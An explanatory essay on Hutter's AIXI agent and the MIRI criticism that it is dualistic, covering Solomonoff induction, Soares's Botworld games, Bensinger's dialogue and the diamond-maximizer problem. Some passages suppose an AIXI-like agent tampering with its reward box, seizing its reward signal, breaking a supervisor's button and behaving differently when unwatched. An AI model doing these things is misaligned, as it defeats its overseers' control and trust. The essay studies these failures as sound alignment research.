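# How Critics of AIXI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute Kept Using It as a Reference Model

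## What is AIXI, and why do its critics call it dualistic?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown world while acting in it. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, published it in 2000. At every turn, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over every world that a computer program could produce, with simpler worlds given more weight. No computer can run it. Hutter thought the field had never stated the problem of artificial intelligence exactly, and offered AIXI as that statement.

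Some of AIXI's closest readers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make smarter-than-human machines reliable and keep them aligned with human interests. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote its technical research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which lists "realistic world-models" as its first problem. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, also at MIRI, later wrote *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of what makes it hard to describe good reasoning for an agent that is part of its world. All four objected that AIXI is outside the world it acts on. This is easy to miss in AIXI's formula, which grew out of a theory of prediction.

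### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff posed a problem in which an environment outputs one bit per turn, and before each bit a predictor must state the probability that it will be a 1. Solomonoff's answer treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the bits come from. A program that is $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. When a new bit arrives, the predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with it. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015) describes the procedure in roughly these terms.

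The weight halves with each added bit because there are $2^N$ possible programs of $N$ bits, so any single long program has to get less. The weights also give the chance that a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, prints the data seen so far when fed fair coin flips. The preference for short programs matches an ordinary habit of thought, which Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate in *Universal Intelligence* with a question from intelligence tests. Asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but people reject it because "twice $k$" is so much simpler.

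This predictor has strong guarantees. Suppose the sequence is computable, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that prints it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Let $p$ be the probability that the predictor gives on each turn to the bit that actually comes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) derives that the sum of $(1-p)^2$ over the whole infinite sequence is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the sum stays below 35. Each turn on which the true bit got less than even odds adds more than a quarter to the sum, so there can be at most 138 such turns. When the source is random, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that the predictor makes at most about $E + \sqrt{E}$ errors, up to a constant factor on the second term, where $E$ is the number made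 by a predictor that knew the source from the start.

### The formula

AIXI adds actions. On turn $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$, and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward. A hypothesis is now a program that takes in a string of actions and puts out a string of percepts. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

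$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. For one complete history, with all the actions and percepts from turn 1 to turn $m$, the last sum covers every program $q$ that prints exactly those percepts when the universal machine $U$ runs it on those actions. It adds up the programs' weights, $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and the total measures how plausible the percepts are, given the actions. The history includes the turns that have already happened, so a program that does not reproduce the percepts so far drops out of the sum. This is AIXI's only learning mechanism. Randomness in the environment needs no separate treatment, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

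The square bracket contains the total reward from the present turn to the last. To its left, maximums over actions alternate with sums over percepts, in the order in which actions and percepts occur. Each later action can therefore depend on what the agent has seen by then. The formula maximizes over actions because the agent chooses them, and uses the weights to average over percepts, which the agent does not control. Hutter compares this alternation to the minimax search of game-playing programs, which uses the opponent's best reply where AIXI uses an average. The "arg" at the far left means that the output is the best action, not its value.

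The remaining symbol, $m$, is the horizon. In Hutter's one-line version, it is the agent's last turn, so the agent's lifetime is set in advance. Soares describes a variant that always looks $h$ turns ahead, and calls the cutoff "arbitrary and disconcerting". In his example, pressing a button gives a reward of −1 immediately, 10 after $h$ turns, and −100 on the turn after that. The −100 always falls one turn past the horizon, so even an agent that fully understands the button keeps pressing it, for a net loss of 91 each time. Soares treats this as a quibble, and it is one, because other versions of AIXI have an infinite horizon and discount distant rewards.

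### Two buttons

Suppose that only two programs are in play, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Divided by their total, 5/32, these become 0.8 and 0.2. Under the 3-bit program button A pays 1 and button B pays nothing. Under the 5-bit program B pays 3 and A pays nothing. With one press left, A is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and B is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and AIXI presses A. (The formula skips the division and compares 1/8 with 3/32, which puts the buttons in the same order.)

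If the agent presses A and receives nothing, this refutes the 3-bit program, which predicted a reward of 1, and all the weight passes to the 5-bit program. If the agent then gets another press, A is worth 0 and B is worth 3, so by the same rule the agent now chooses B instead of A.

Planning two presses ahead shows what the alternation is for. An agent that had to commit to both presses beforehand could do no better than pressing A twice, for an expected reward of 1.6. AIXI can choose its second press after seeing the result of the first. If it starts with A, then with probability 0.8 it earns 1 and presses A again, for a total of 2. With probability 0.2 it earns nothing, learns that the 5-bit program is the right one, and presses B for 3. The average is 2.2, compared with 2.0 for starting with B. Part of the value of pressing A first is therefore the information it provides, and the formula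 accounts for this without a special term for curiosity. Soares's prose summary, in which AIXI scores whole sequences of actions and carries out the first step of the best one, would give 1.6. The slip doesn't harm Soares's argument, but it omits a good part of what makes AIXI clever.

The weighting AIXI uses to choose its next action can also be used to score any agent. The Legg-Hutter measure is the sum of an agent's expected total rewards across all computable environments, with each environment's figure halved once for every bit in its shortest description. To keep the sum finite, the total reward in any environment cannot exceed 1. Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because it can do nothing outside chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of its actions and their results scores higher because it gets some reward in nearly every environment.

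In the two-button world with one press, ignoring the cap on rewards, an agent that presses A scores 1/8 and one that presses B scores 3/32. AIXI compares these same figures, so it gets the highest score on the measure by construction. Whether that proves it acts well is disputed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound on universal intelligence, and names the incomputability of both AIXI and the measure as the main difficulty.

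### Where the agent is missing

Each of the two programs takes the action as input and returns a reward that depends on it. AIXI can therefore work out what would happen if it pressed B, even on a turn when it is certain to press A, by running the programs with B as the input. Soares points out that this works because the set-up specifies in advance which symbols are the agent's actions and defines the environment in terms of them.

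Something also had to multiply 0.8 by 1 and 0.2 by 3, compare the products and press a button. Neither program contains that computation, because they describe only the buttons and payouts. Considering all programs instead of two doesn't help, because every hypothesis still takes actions as input, without explaining where they come from, and outputs percepts. A program can simulate a machine that does arithmetic and presses buttons, but that machine would be one more object in the environment, and the actions that count as AIXI's own would still come from outside the program.

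Hutter's diagram shows the agent and environment as two Turing machines, each of which writes on a tape that the other reads. They share only those two tapes, and their work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". Soares calls this an "impregnable separation" with two slits in it, one for sensory information and one for motor signals. The environment can therefore affect the agent only by sending it percepts, and cannot wear it out, rewrite it or switch it off. Hutter does not contest this description. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI "a Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's doctrine that mind and body are separate, and explain that nothing in the environment ever overwrites its policy.

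AIXI also differs in kind from the hypotheses it considers. They are programs, or in more general treatments processes that a program can approximate from below, but AIXI itself is not computable. Weighing all programs requires determining which of them ever print the right percepts, and no algorithm can do that for every program, since some run forever without printing anything. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable, which means that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right one, though nobody could tell when it had. In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI in its default form is not limit-computable. One difficulty is that two actions may be exactly equal in value, and it is hard to determine whether they are. Another comes from the usual way of defining value over an infinite future. They found a limit-computable version that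 accepts any action within a small margin of the best and defines value differently.

So AIXI is a more powerful kind of object than any of the worlds on its list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that if the environment contains another agent that implements AIXI, the true environment is no longer among those that AIXI considers. An AIXI placed inside its own world would face the same problem, because that world would contain AIXI itself.

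### Does a computable version close the gap?

Hutter built a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only candidate agents whose programs have length $l$ and run for at most $t$ steps per turn. He also worked out an obvious alternative, which applies those limits to the hypotheses, keeping only environments that short, fast programs can compute, and then plans as before. He set it aside because it is guaranteed only to beat planners that search by brute force, and a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

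Before its first turn, AIXItl searches all possible proofs up to a chosen length for ones showing that some program never overstates the reward it can expect. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than $l$ bits, and discards the rest, including any that would act well but lack a proof. On each turn, it runs each remaining program for up to $t$ steps to get a proposed action and an estimate of future reward, then takes the action with the highest estimate. There can be about $2^l$ of these programs, so a turn takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, which is about a million times $t$ even at $l = 20$. Hutter proves that no program within the same limits, and with a short enough proof of this kind, ever justifies a higher estimate.

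Soares argues that such limits do not let the agent include itself in its model of the world. A predictor that considers only environments needing at most $t$ steps per turn must itself run for more than $t$ steps per turn to simulate them all. Any world that contains the predictor has to run it, so that world also needs more than $t$ steps, and the predictor gives it probability zero. Soares cites AIXItl as an example, but the argument strictly applies to the design that Hutter set aside, because AIXItl limits the agents and its estimates still refer to the full, unlimited list of environments. Even so, any predictor that works by running each of its hypotheses needs more computation than any one of them.

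### Dualistic and embedded agents

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. When it fails, an agent can be left with no hypotheses at all. For example, if the two-button agent presses A and receives 2, both of its programs are refuted and it has no weight left to calculate with. The full AIXI always has hypotheses left, because some program will print any finite record. But its guarantees weaken if the true environment is not among them. Demski and Garrabrant explain that its predictions remain good relative to the programs on its list, since its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any given program by no more than that program's length in bits. However, the weights may swing between hypotheses forever, stated probabilities may fail to match frequencies, and the agent may misidentify what causes what.

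Leike and Hutter agree that agents like AIXI typically do well only if realizability holds, but they regard the assumption as rather weak because the list of environments is so large. This is fair for a world that interacts with the agent only through the agent's inputs and outputs. But a world that contains AIXI is not on the list, so the list's size doesn't help in that case.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI *dualistic*. Such an agent, like their character Alexei playing a video game, exists outside its environment and interacts with it only through set channels. It has to be larger than the environment, and it tends not to reason about itself, because it is made of different stuff from the things it reasons about. An *embedded* agent, like their character Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment,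 it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts are similar to those of everything else. These features are related. An agent can improve itself because it has parts to rearrange, and a world much bigger than the agent may contain copies of it, making it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

The critics object to AIXI's dualism, though people easily mistake this for a complaint that AIXI is impractical. *The Problem with AIXI*, a post setting out its author's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against AIXI, rejects Solomonoff induction as a foundation for artificial intelligence "not because it's an uncomputable idealization, but because it's Cartesian". The two-button agent is easy to compute and still has this flaw. A pocket calculator could work out its choices, but neither of its hypotheses would include the calculator.

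## What goes wrong when AIXI is placed inside the world it acts on?

An agent can leave itself out of its model of the world and still do well, as long as nothing in that world depends on the agent's inner workings. In 2014 Soares posted two games on the discussion forum LessWrong in which part of the world does depend on them. The player in both is AIXItl because, unlike AIXI, it could run on a big enough computer. A much simpler program does better than AIXItl in both games.

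### The Precommitment game

The first game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots carry programmable computers and can read each other's code. The board has two cells, and the game lasts five steps. One robot, Rob, starts in the left cell, its home, with an item worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with an item worth $100. Omega's shields stop Rob from destroying it before the game ends. The player writes Rob's program and scores the total value of the items that robots in the left cell hold at the end of the game.

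Omega is willing to swap. On the third step both robots drop their items, on the fourth Rob picks up the $100, and on the fifth Rob carries it home. But Omega will drop its item only if it is sure that Rob will do the same, and it can't find out by simulating Rob, whose computer may be running something enormous. So it looks at the first eight registers (memory slots) of Rob's computer and checks that they make Rob's next move obvious. This check will reject some robots that would have kept the bargain, but Omega accepts that because it only wants to avoid trusting one that would not.

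Registers R0, R1 and R2 hold the running program, its input and its output. Omega's demands on the other five are as follows.

| Register | What it must contain |
| --- | --- |
| R3 | Nothing |
| R4 | The command to drop the item |
| R5 | A loop that waits for the next step, then runs R6 |
| R6 | A program that copies R4 into the output register, then runs R7 |
| R7 | A loop that waits for the next step, then runs any code Rob likes |

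The waiting loops work because Botworld empties the output register just before each step, so a loop that ends only when that register is empty keeps the computer waiting until the next step begins. A robot that passes the check must wait, issue the command to drop, and wait again before R7 hands control to a program stored elsewhere. That program can then have the robot pick up the $100 and go home.

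MIRI published a short program that does all this, but it follows a fixed script, and Soares admits that it is "hardly a rational agent". He is more interested in a general learner, so he imagines loading a very large AIXItl onto Rob's computer. AIXItl receives its observations through Rob's input register and sends its actions through the output register. Its reward is the score if Rob finishes at home, and zero otherwise. Because AIXItl has to learn the rules, a single game would be an unfair test, so the game repeats indefinitely. Rob's computer keeps its contents between rounds.

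AIXItl can put any command in the output register, including the command to drop the item on the third step. But its actions control only that register, so it can't choose what goes in R3 to R7. The computer keeps running AIXItl on every step, whereas Omega wants to see the computer in a waiting loop. Omega therefore never drops its item, and the best AIXItl can do is stay at home with $1 while the scripted robot makes $100. Training doesn't help, because AIXItl may correctly learn that Omega never drops anything, but no commands it can send would change that. Raising the limits $l$ and $t$ doesn't help either. Soares adds that the full AIXI would fail in the same way in a version of Botworld powerful enough to contain it.

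Soares denies that this game is built to punish one particular agent, though he acknowledges that such a game is always possible. Omega asks for the same arrangement of registers from any robot, and Rob is free to read Omega's code. An agent that could rearrange its own registers ought to work out what Omega wants after enough rounds. This seems right, but the game favours agents that can rewrite themselves, and whether an ideal agent needs that ability is part of the dispute.

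One could also object that an AIXItl outside Botworld, asked to pick Rob's program, could win easily by choosing the scripted one. Soares agrees, and says that this is his point. The algorithm fails inside Botworld because its own program becomes a second output, which Omega reads and AIXItl can't control.

Soares concludes that among agents inside their world, AIXItl is not superior to every other agent with the same limits on time and length. A commenter replied that Hutter's theorem claims less than that, because it covers only programs that come with a suitable proof about their own performance. The correction is accurate, but it doesn't make AIXItl superior here, because the theorem concerns environments that respond to the agent's actions, and Omega responds to the agent's registers.

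### The Heating Up games

Few trading partners can read each other's memory, and Soares built the first game to make the failure sharp, not realistic. His second game uses heat instead. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | 1 each |

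Rob can exploit only after a long computation, which heats its hardware enough for Omega to notice. A suspicious Omega defects if Rob heats up and cooperates if it doesn't. An agent that knows this should avoid heavy computation, cooperate, and collect 2. AIXItl can't avoid heavy computation, because it runs through a vast number of programs on every turn, even when it ends up cooperating. Its hardware heats up, so Omega defects and AIXItl gets 1.

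One commenter suggested that Rob could run hot on purpose in every round and cooperate anyway, until Omega found that it could learn nothing from the heat. This might work against an Omega that cares about its own payoff, because Omega loses a point each time it punishes a cooperative Rob, but it doesn't work against one committed to defecting at any sign of heat.

In 2014 Soares considered whether AIXI could stay outside the world as a yardstick, with researchers rating real agents by how close they come to it. He objected that the Legg-Hutter measure also assumes an agent separate from its environment. In 2015 he made the objection precise with a new version of the game.

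In this version the agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but requires reversing a hash (finding an input that produces a given scrambled output), which takes a great deal of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. A hot agent therefore gets 0 whatever it does, while a cool agent gets 1 for P and 10 for X.

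The Legg-Hutter measure cannot include this game, because every environment in its sum receives the agent's actions and nothing else. Suppose that agent $A_1$ plays P by reflex, and agent $A_2$ plays P after a billion steps of thought. Every environment $M$ receives the same input from both, so it has to pay both the same:

$$R_M(A_1) = R_M(A_2)$$

The box gives $A_1$ a reward of 1 and $A_2$ nothing. No environment in the sum behaves like that, so an agent could have the highest possible score on the measure and still fail to win any prize.

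A reader of the 2015 report wondered whether the agent could have a temperature sensor, which would make its heat one more observation. The agent would then learn that high readings come before zero rewards. But the readings are useful only if the agent can respond by thinking less, and AIXItl has no action that does this.

Even the best possible score in the 2015 game is unclear. Whether a clever agent could find X without overheating depends on its hardware and the details of its surroundings. To work out the best score, someone would have to specify which part of the world is the agent and what that part could have done differently. Hutter's definitions settle both questions, and Soares included answering them in his statement of the problem.

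### Wiring the output to the source code

The obvious fix is to connect AIXItl's output to the registers that hold its program, so that it could fill R3 to R7 as Omega demands. Soares replies that the resulting agent "is no longer AIXItl". AIXI plans on the assumption that the same formula will choose all its later actions, which is false once the agent has replaced its program. One commenter traced this assumption to AIXI's equation, which sums over all the percepts the environment might send but not over other ways the agent's own future actions might come about.

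The known guarantees are also lost. Researchers can show, for example, that AIXI's model of its environment gets more accurate as data comes in, but they can say very little about an agent that picks its own next program. Soares points out that the new program might not model its environment at all. He thought some modified version might learn to win the Precommitment game while otherwise acting like AIXItl, but nobody at MIRI knew how to build one.

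Alex Mennen, a commenter, expected the rewired agent to do very badly because it would start with no idea of what rewriting itself does. The first program it switched to would almost certainly be useless. But Mennen attributed this to ignorance, which would be just as dangerous for an agent that did see itself as part of the world. The scripted robot wins because someone who knew the rules wrote it, which is a good reason not to conclude much from the gap between $1 and $100. There is still a difference between an agent that would probably break itself and one that could not pass Omega's check even by accident.

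Another commenter proposed safer wiring. AIXItl would run as a virtual machine, and each of its actions would be a short program that was certain to finish and couldn't touch the robot's backup. The robot would back up its whole state, run the program, and then restore the backup. AIXItl would still send actions and receive observations in the usual way, so the formula would still describe it, even though the robot would be rewriting its own code. The commenter took this to refute Soares's main claim.

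It does show that the failure depends on how the engineers connect AIXItl to its body. Such a robot might well pass Omega's check. But the design moves the boundary between agent and world without removing it, since AIXItl has no control over the backup, as the commenter admitted. An Omega that required that part of the memory to be empty would beat AIXItl again.

Soares said that a useful rewired AIXItl was probably possible, but that it seemed "a pretty backwards way to go about studying self-modification" when researchers could use a model designed for the purpose. One candidate came from Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which defines a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify.

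### What Soares conceded

Soares limited his criticism. He called AIXI "a powerful toy model", and said that with suitable rewards one equation would solve computer vision, language recognition and many other hard problems. A physical AIXItl would be extraordinarily powerful. Hutter had not designed the model to study self-modification, and an agent as strong as AIXI might never need to make itself smarter. But Soares worried that real agents sometimes need to change their own code for other reasons, such as making a credible promise or keeping their hardware cool. He wanted readers to accept that a physical AIXItl would fall short of the ideal, and that building general intelligence takes more than approximating AIXI ever more closely. In the comments he called these claims fairly weak and obvious.

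Soares conceded even more about Solomonoff induction. With enough data, it would arrive at a perfect model of a computable universe that it observed from outside. It can't have a perfect model of a universe it is inside, but neither can anything else, and Soares thought it unreasonable to ask for one. It could still give "one of the best computable approximations around". He had no complaint about how it learns, because it uses Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. He doubted its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Weighting programs by simplicity might turn out to be right, but he was "far from convinced". He could imagine evidence that would persuade him the universe is uncomputable, and a prior that covers only computable universes rules out that conclusion.

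A commenter asked Soares how far he was trying to work out naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, and he answered "Zero." He didn't spend much time thinking about AIXI. He was inclined to note that it was no use to him for studying self-modification and move on to toy models that fitted his problems better. He wrote the post because the flaws he found obvious were not obvious to everyone. He also thought that ignoring AIXI "isn't the most cunning strategy for forming relationships with other AGI researchers" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), some of whom cared about it a great deal. He hoped to tell them exactly where the model fell short for him and to find collaborators.

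On this account, Soares engaged with AIXI partly for diplomatic reasons. He was replying to a critic who had just called naturalized induction unproductive research, and he may have been playing down his interest to avoid arguing about strategy, which he twice declined to do. But he had no obvious reason to invent the remark about other researchers. Still, the remark fits awkwardly with the 2015 report, where he presented naturalized induction as an open problem and used Solomonoff's and Hutter's work as the model for stating it.

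### Bensinger's harsher verdict

Rob Bensinger, another writer affiliated with MIRI, published *The Problem with AIXI* in March 2014. It begins by crediting AIXI with bringing rigour and precision to the discussion of general intelligence, but Bensinger wanted to replace Solomonoff induction altogether. Whereas Soares had described things that AIXItl cannot do, Bensinger argued that AIXI cannot properly learn some facts about itself.

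He listed three symptoms. AIXI expects its experience to go on forever, so it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. It maximizes only its reward signal, so it will seize control of that signal if it can. It also will not improve its hardware intelligently, because it doesn't represent its thinking as depending on its hardware.

The post is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI who keeps suggesting fixes. Xia first proposes a scanner that reports the state of AIXItl's transistors, so that AIXItl can study its own body. Bensinger accepts that AIXItl would learn to predict the scanner's readings, but replies that it would still assume its future actions will follow from its present memories. The formula builds in this assumption, and no reading could be evidence against it.

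Xia then suggests that the programmers train AIXI by punishing it a little more with each step it takes towards a cliff, so that it stays away from cliffs without ever needing to understand death. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn what its programmers consider dangerous, but would be unprepared for a danger they had not thought of. It might also suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff and jump to find out, since the small punishments would not outweigh that reward. And it would notice that punishment comes only when a human hand is near the button, and would approach the edge again when nobody was watching.

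Bensinger also explains why AIXI would not come to expect its own end just by observing the world. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen so far and then stops for good needs more instructions than the shortest program that reproduces the same history and continues, so it gets less weight. AIXI has never experienced a stop, so none of its observations are evidence against the shorter program. The argument is less secure than it looks because, as Cole Wyeth commented more than a decade later, some programs loop forever without printing anything more. AIXI therefore does consider histories that end, and in some cases an ending could be its most plausible hypothesis.

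AIXI connects its experience to the world by a single fixed rule: it experiences whatever the true program prints. Bensinger proposed using "bridge hypotheses" instead. His agent would consider many possible links between its experiences and physical processes in a world, and adjust their probabilities as evidence comes in. Xia objects that Bensinger has not done the mathematics and that his alternative might be worse. Bensinger calls this "a completely reasonable worry" but says that AIXI would be just as flawed either way.

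Some readers thought updateless decision theory already solved the problem. An agent that follows this theory looks for every place in a possible world where something depends on the output of its decision procedure, and picks the output with the best overall results. It would see that smashing its computer removes one of those places, without needing a special rule to connect itself to the machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this might settle one part of the problem, but that it left open which universes the agent should consider, how it should recognise its own computation inside them, and how it could reason about a world too large to simulate.

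### The replies

The most persistent objection came from a commenter called Cyan, a practising Bayesian statistician, who asked why AIXI could not learn, as people do, that it has a body and can die. Cyan argued that if human reasoning is a kind of computation, AIXI's list of programs already includes some that contain the knowledge people have. After long enough training, the shortest programs that fit the data should accurately describe the physical world, including the machine that AIXI runs on.

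Bensinger answered that AIXI can consider every way the world might be, but not every way that it might be located in the world. It can represent a world containing a machine that behaves very much like AIXI, but it can't represent that it is that machine. But he also told Cyan that the problem was less a lack of useful hypotheses than that they would get too little weight. He later said his main criticism was of the prior. Soares also had doubts about the prior, so their views on induction were closer than their tone suggests.

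Soares told Cyan that his post did not claim that Solomonoff induction was incapable of learning such facts. But when Cyan quoted his earlier statement that an agent of this kind could not understand the idea of heat causing errors in its memory, Soares stood by it. He explained that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its reasoning, but it "wouldn't pay a penny" to protect those chips from a cosmic ray, because it would not expect a change in the chips to change its reasoning.

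Cyan was eventually persuaded after trying to spell out the kind of program that AIXI would need. One such program would simulate the whole room, down to the voltages in the computer that runs AIXI. On each turn, it would take AIXI's action as input and set the voltage on the simulated computer's output wire to match. Even if a laser cut the simulated computer in half, the next action would still appear on the wire. "Found the Cartesian boundary!" Cyan wrote. In a later comment, Cyan was less certain and asked whether the formula really has to work this way.

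The commenter V_V proposed a way around the boundary. Some programs on AIXI's list ignore its actions after a certain turn and give control of its body to another program in the world. These programs describe fairly well what happens when AIXI is rewritten, or destroyed if the other program does nothing. V_V acknowledged that the successor could only be an approximation of AIXI, because everything in these worlds is computable and AIXI is not. It is harder to explain how AIXI could give such hypotheses enough weight before it makes a mistake that it can't undo. V_V thought that humans manage this through inborn caution and teaching, and that something similar might work for AIXI. An opponent objected that no agent is safe in every world of this kind, since an action that ruins it in one world may be necessary to avoid ruin in another. V_V didn't think this was a real disagreement.

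Another commenter, itaibn0, imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places that share all their data. Whenever one of them is destroyed, AIXI stops receiving observations from that place and can no longer act there, so it should learn to protect the rest. A sceptic asked how it would get from "no signal from New York" to "my goals are at risk". In reply, itaibn0 said that if losing machines did not make AIXI's goals harder to reach, even an agent that understood its place in the world would have no reason to mind. This reply works well for partial losses, but learning to protect the last machine is harder, since AIXI has to extrapolate to a total loss that it has never experienced.

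Bensinger argued that something better than AIXI must be possible, because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. Cyan answered that children would constantly kill themselves by such mistakes if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger agreed, and said his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without any idea of death but eventually acquired one.

Hutter apparently thought AIXI could learn about its own hardware by observing it. Wyeth discussed the problem with him and summarised his view in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*. An agent with a camera sees its own arm move when it acts. AIXI would look for patterns in what it sees and so build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces its actions. Hutter therefore did not expect the problem to matter in practice. The exception is important, though, because Omega inspects the part that produces the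 actions. Years later, Wyeth and Hutter analysed these commonly alleged failures rigorously.

Bensinger also showed his drafts to three AIXI specialists and posted comments from them anonymously. One found the dialogue much more thoughtful than most criticism of AIXI and called it good philosophy. Another defended AIXI in detail, and saw no real difference between having no more observations and seeing only black forever with a fixed reward, which AIXI can predict like anything else. This specialist granted that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but said that humans can't either, and perhaps no agent can. The specialist also argued that AIXI already considers the possibility of damage, because a world where one action has the effect of another from turn 718 on is a different computable environment.

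The specialist's argument assumes that the chip running AIXI is never harmed and that only its inputs and outputs can change. On that assumption, it is a good answer to Bensinger's doubts about what AIXI could learn, but it doesn't address the Precommitment game. To an AIXItl running on Rob's computer, Botworld is an ordinary computable environment where it sends commands, receives observations, and Omega never drops its item. AIXItl can learn all of this perfectly and still end the game with $1.

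## Why keep using a model that cannot be built and rests on a false assumption?

In 2014 Soares said that AIXI was no use to him for studying self-modification. A year later he cited the work behind it as an example of how to study a machine that nobody yet knows how to build. He did so in *MIRI's Approach*, a July 2015 post for MIRI's summer fundraiser that explained how a three-person research team chose its problems.

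The team asked what it would be "unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler", usually assuming vast computing power and a very simple goal. Soares then dropped any problem that mathematicians could not yet work on, that ordinary AI research would probably solve anyway, or that people could safely leave to a future machine. He expected few objections to these filters, but he called it controversial to claim that asking the team's question uncovers problems whose solutions will help make AI safer, whatever its design.

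A distrust of testing lay behind this. Soares describes an experiment from 2002 in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One evolved circuit did not use the capacitors that a human designer would have used. It worked as a radio, picking up and amplifying an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio. Soares concludes that people who build something smarter than themselves must test it and also understand why its search should find only acceptable solutions.

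Theory can expose a system's blind spots before any test does. Soares gives the example of probability theory, which lets researchers look for hypotheses that a system can never learn because it gives them a prior probability of zero. The critics were able to find this kind of gap in AIXI because Hutter had specified its full list of hypotheses, and a world containing AIXI was not on it.

### A box that cannot be broken

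Soares imagines a computer the size of Jupiter, on which some jobs would be easy to program. Suppose an indestructible box shows a picture and some questions about it, scores the answers, and starts again. A bounded version of AIXI, whose hypotheses about the box are all the Turing machines up to some size, would get very good at answering. If the box presented conversations instead of pictures, the same program would learn to handle language. In this limited sense, Soares says, researchers already knew how to solve computer vision and language processing, though in practice language was still "nowhere near 'solved'" in 2015.

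The box has to be indestructible because the program chooses plans by their score alone. If the top score is 10 a round, honest answers average 9, and 100 rounds remain, honest answers would earn 900. Spending five rounds prying the box open and then fixing it to award 10 every time would earn 950, so the program would do that if it could.

Soares makes the box indestructible, which guarantees part of what AIXI's formula assumes. The box and the computer exchange questions, answers and scores, but the box never reads the computer's memory or is affected by its heat. Soares is therefore using AIXI in a setting where its false assumption is true. The computer would need the same protection as the box, since this program is no better than AIXI at recognizing threats to its own hardware. With that proviso, Soares says that researchers roughly know how to use brute force to solve any reinforcement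 learning problem, meaning any problem in which an agent learns from a reward signal.

### A universe full of diamond

Soares then gives the same computer a different job, filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The computer has internet access, robotic factories and laboratories, and it may get the carbon by any means. The goal fits in one sentence, but Soares says nobody knew how to write the program.

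The program would have to model the world, predict what each possible plan would do to it, and rank the results by how much diamond they contain. (Soares admits that a real agent would mix these steps together.) The first difficulty is with the model. AIXI can compare plans by running its hypotheses, which are themselves programs, and reading the rewards they output, but that output doesn't include the amount of diamond. To count diamond, the program would have to look inside each hypothesis and find whatever represents carbon atoms and the bonds between them.

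AIXI's formula provides no way to find a diamond in a program's model of the world, because it weights programs by length and ignores how they are organised. Two programs could print the same percepts forever even if one tracked atoms and the other tracked quantum fields.

Any labels would also have to remain usable when the computer's model of physics changes. A computer that starts by modelling the world as made of atoms may discover that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and it must still be able to identify diamond. MIRI calls this the problem of ontology identification. People seem to cope by reasoning "outwards from the middle", starting with things like rocks and other people and learning later about atoms, without ever being certain that they have found the most fundamental level. Soares did not know what data structure would let a program do the same. He reports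 that MIRI had found neither a deep insight nor a clever hack for precisely defining an agent that pursues facts about the world and not just favourable percepts.

One possible solution is to have a person press a reward button whenever the computer does something useful for making diamond. The programmers can then identify the reward by hand, which turns the task back into the kind that AIXI handles. Soares grants that this is much easier. But it relies on the supervisor's judgement, and he doubts that a signal controlled by a supervisor much less intelligent than the computer will always be enough to produce correct behaviour. The computer can also break the button.

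The difficulty with diamond is separate from AIXI's dualism. A computer outside the universe, fully separated from it as in Hutter's diagram, would still lack a method for counting diamonds. Studying AIXI therefore helped Soares find a second gap in the theory, which would remain even if someone fixed how the theory treats the boundary between agent and world.

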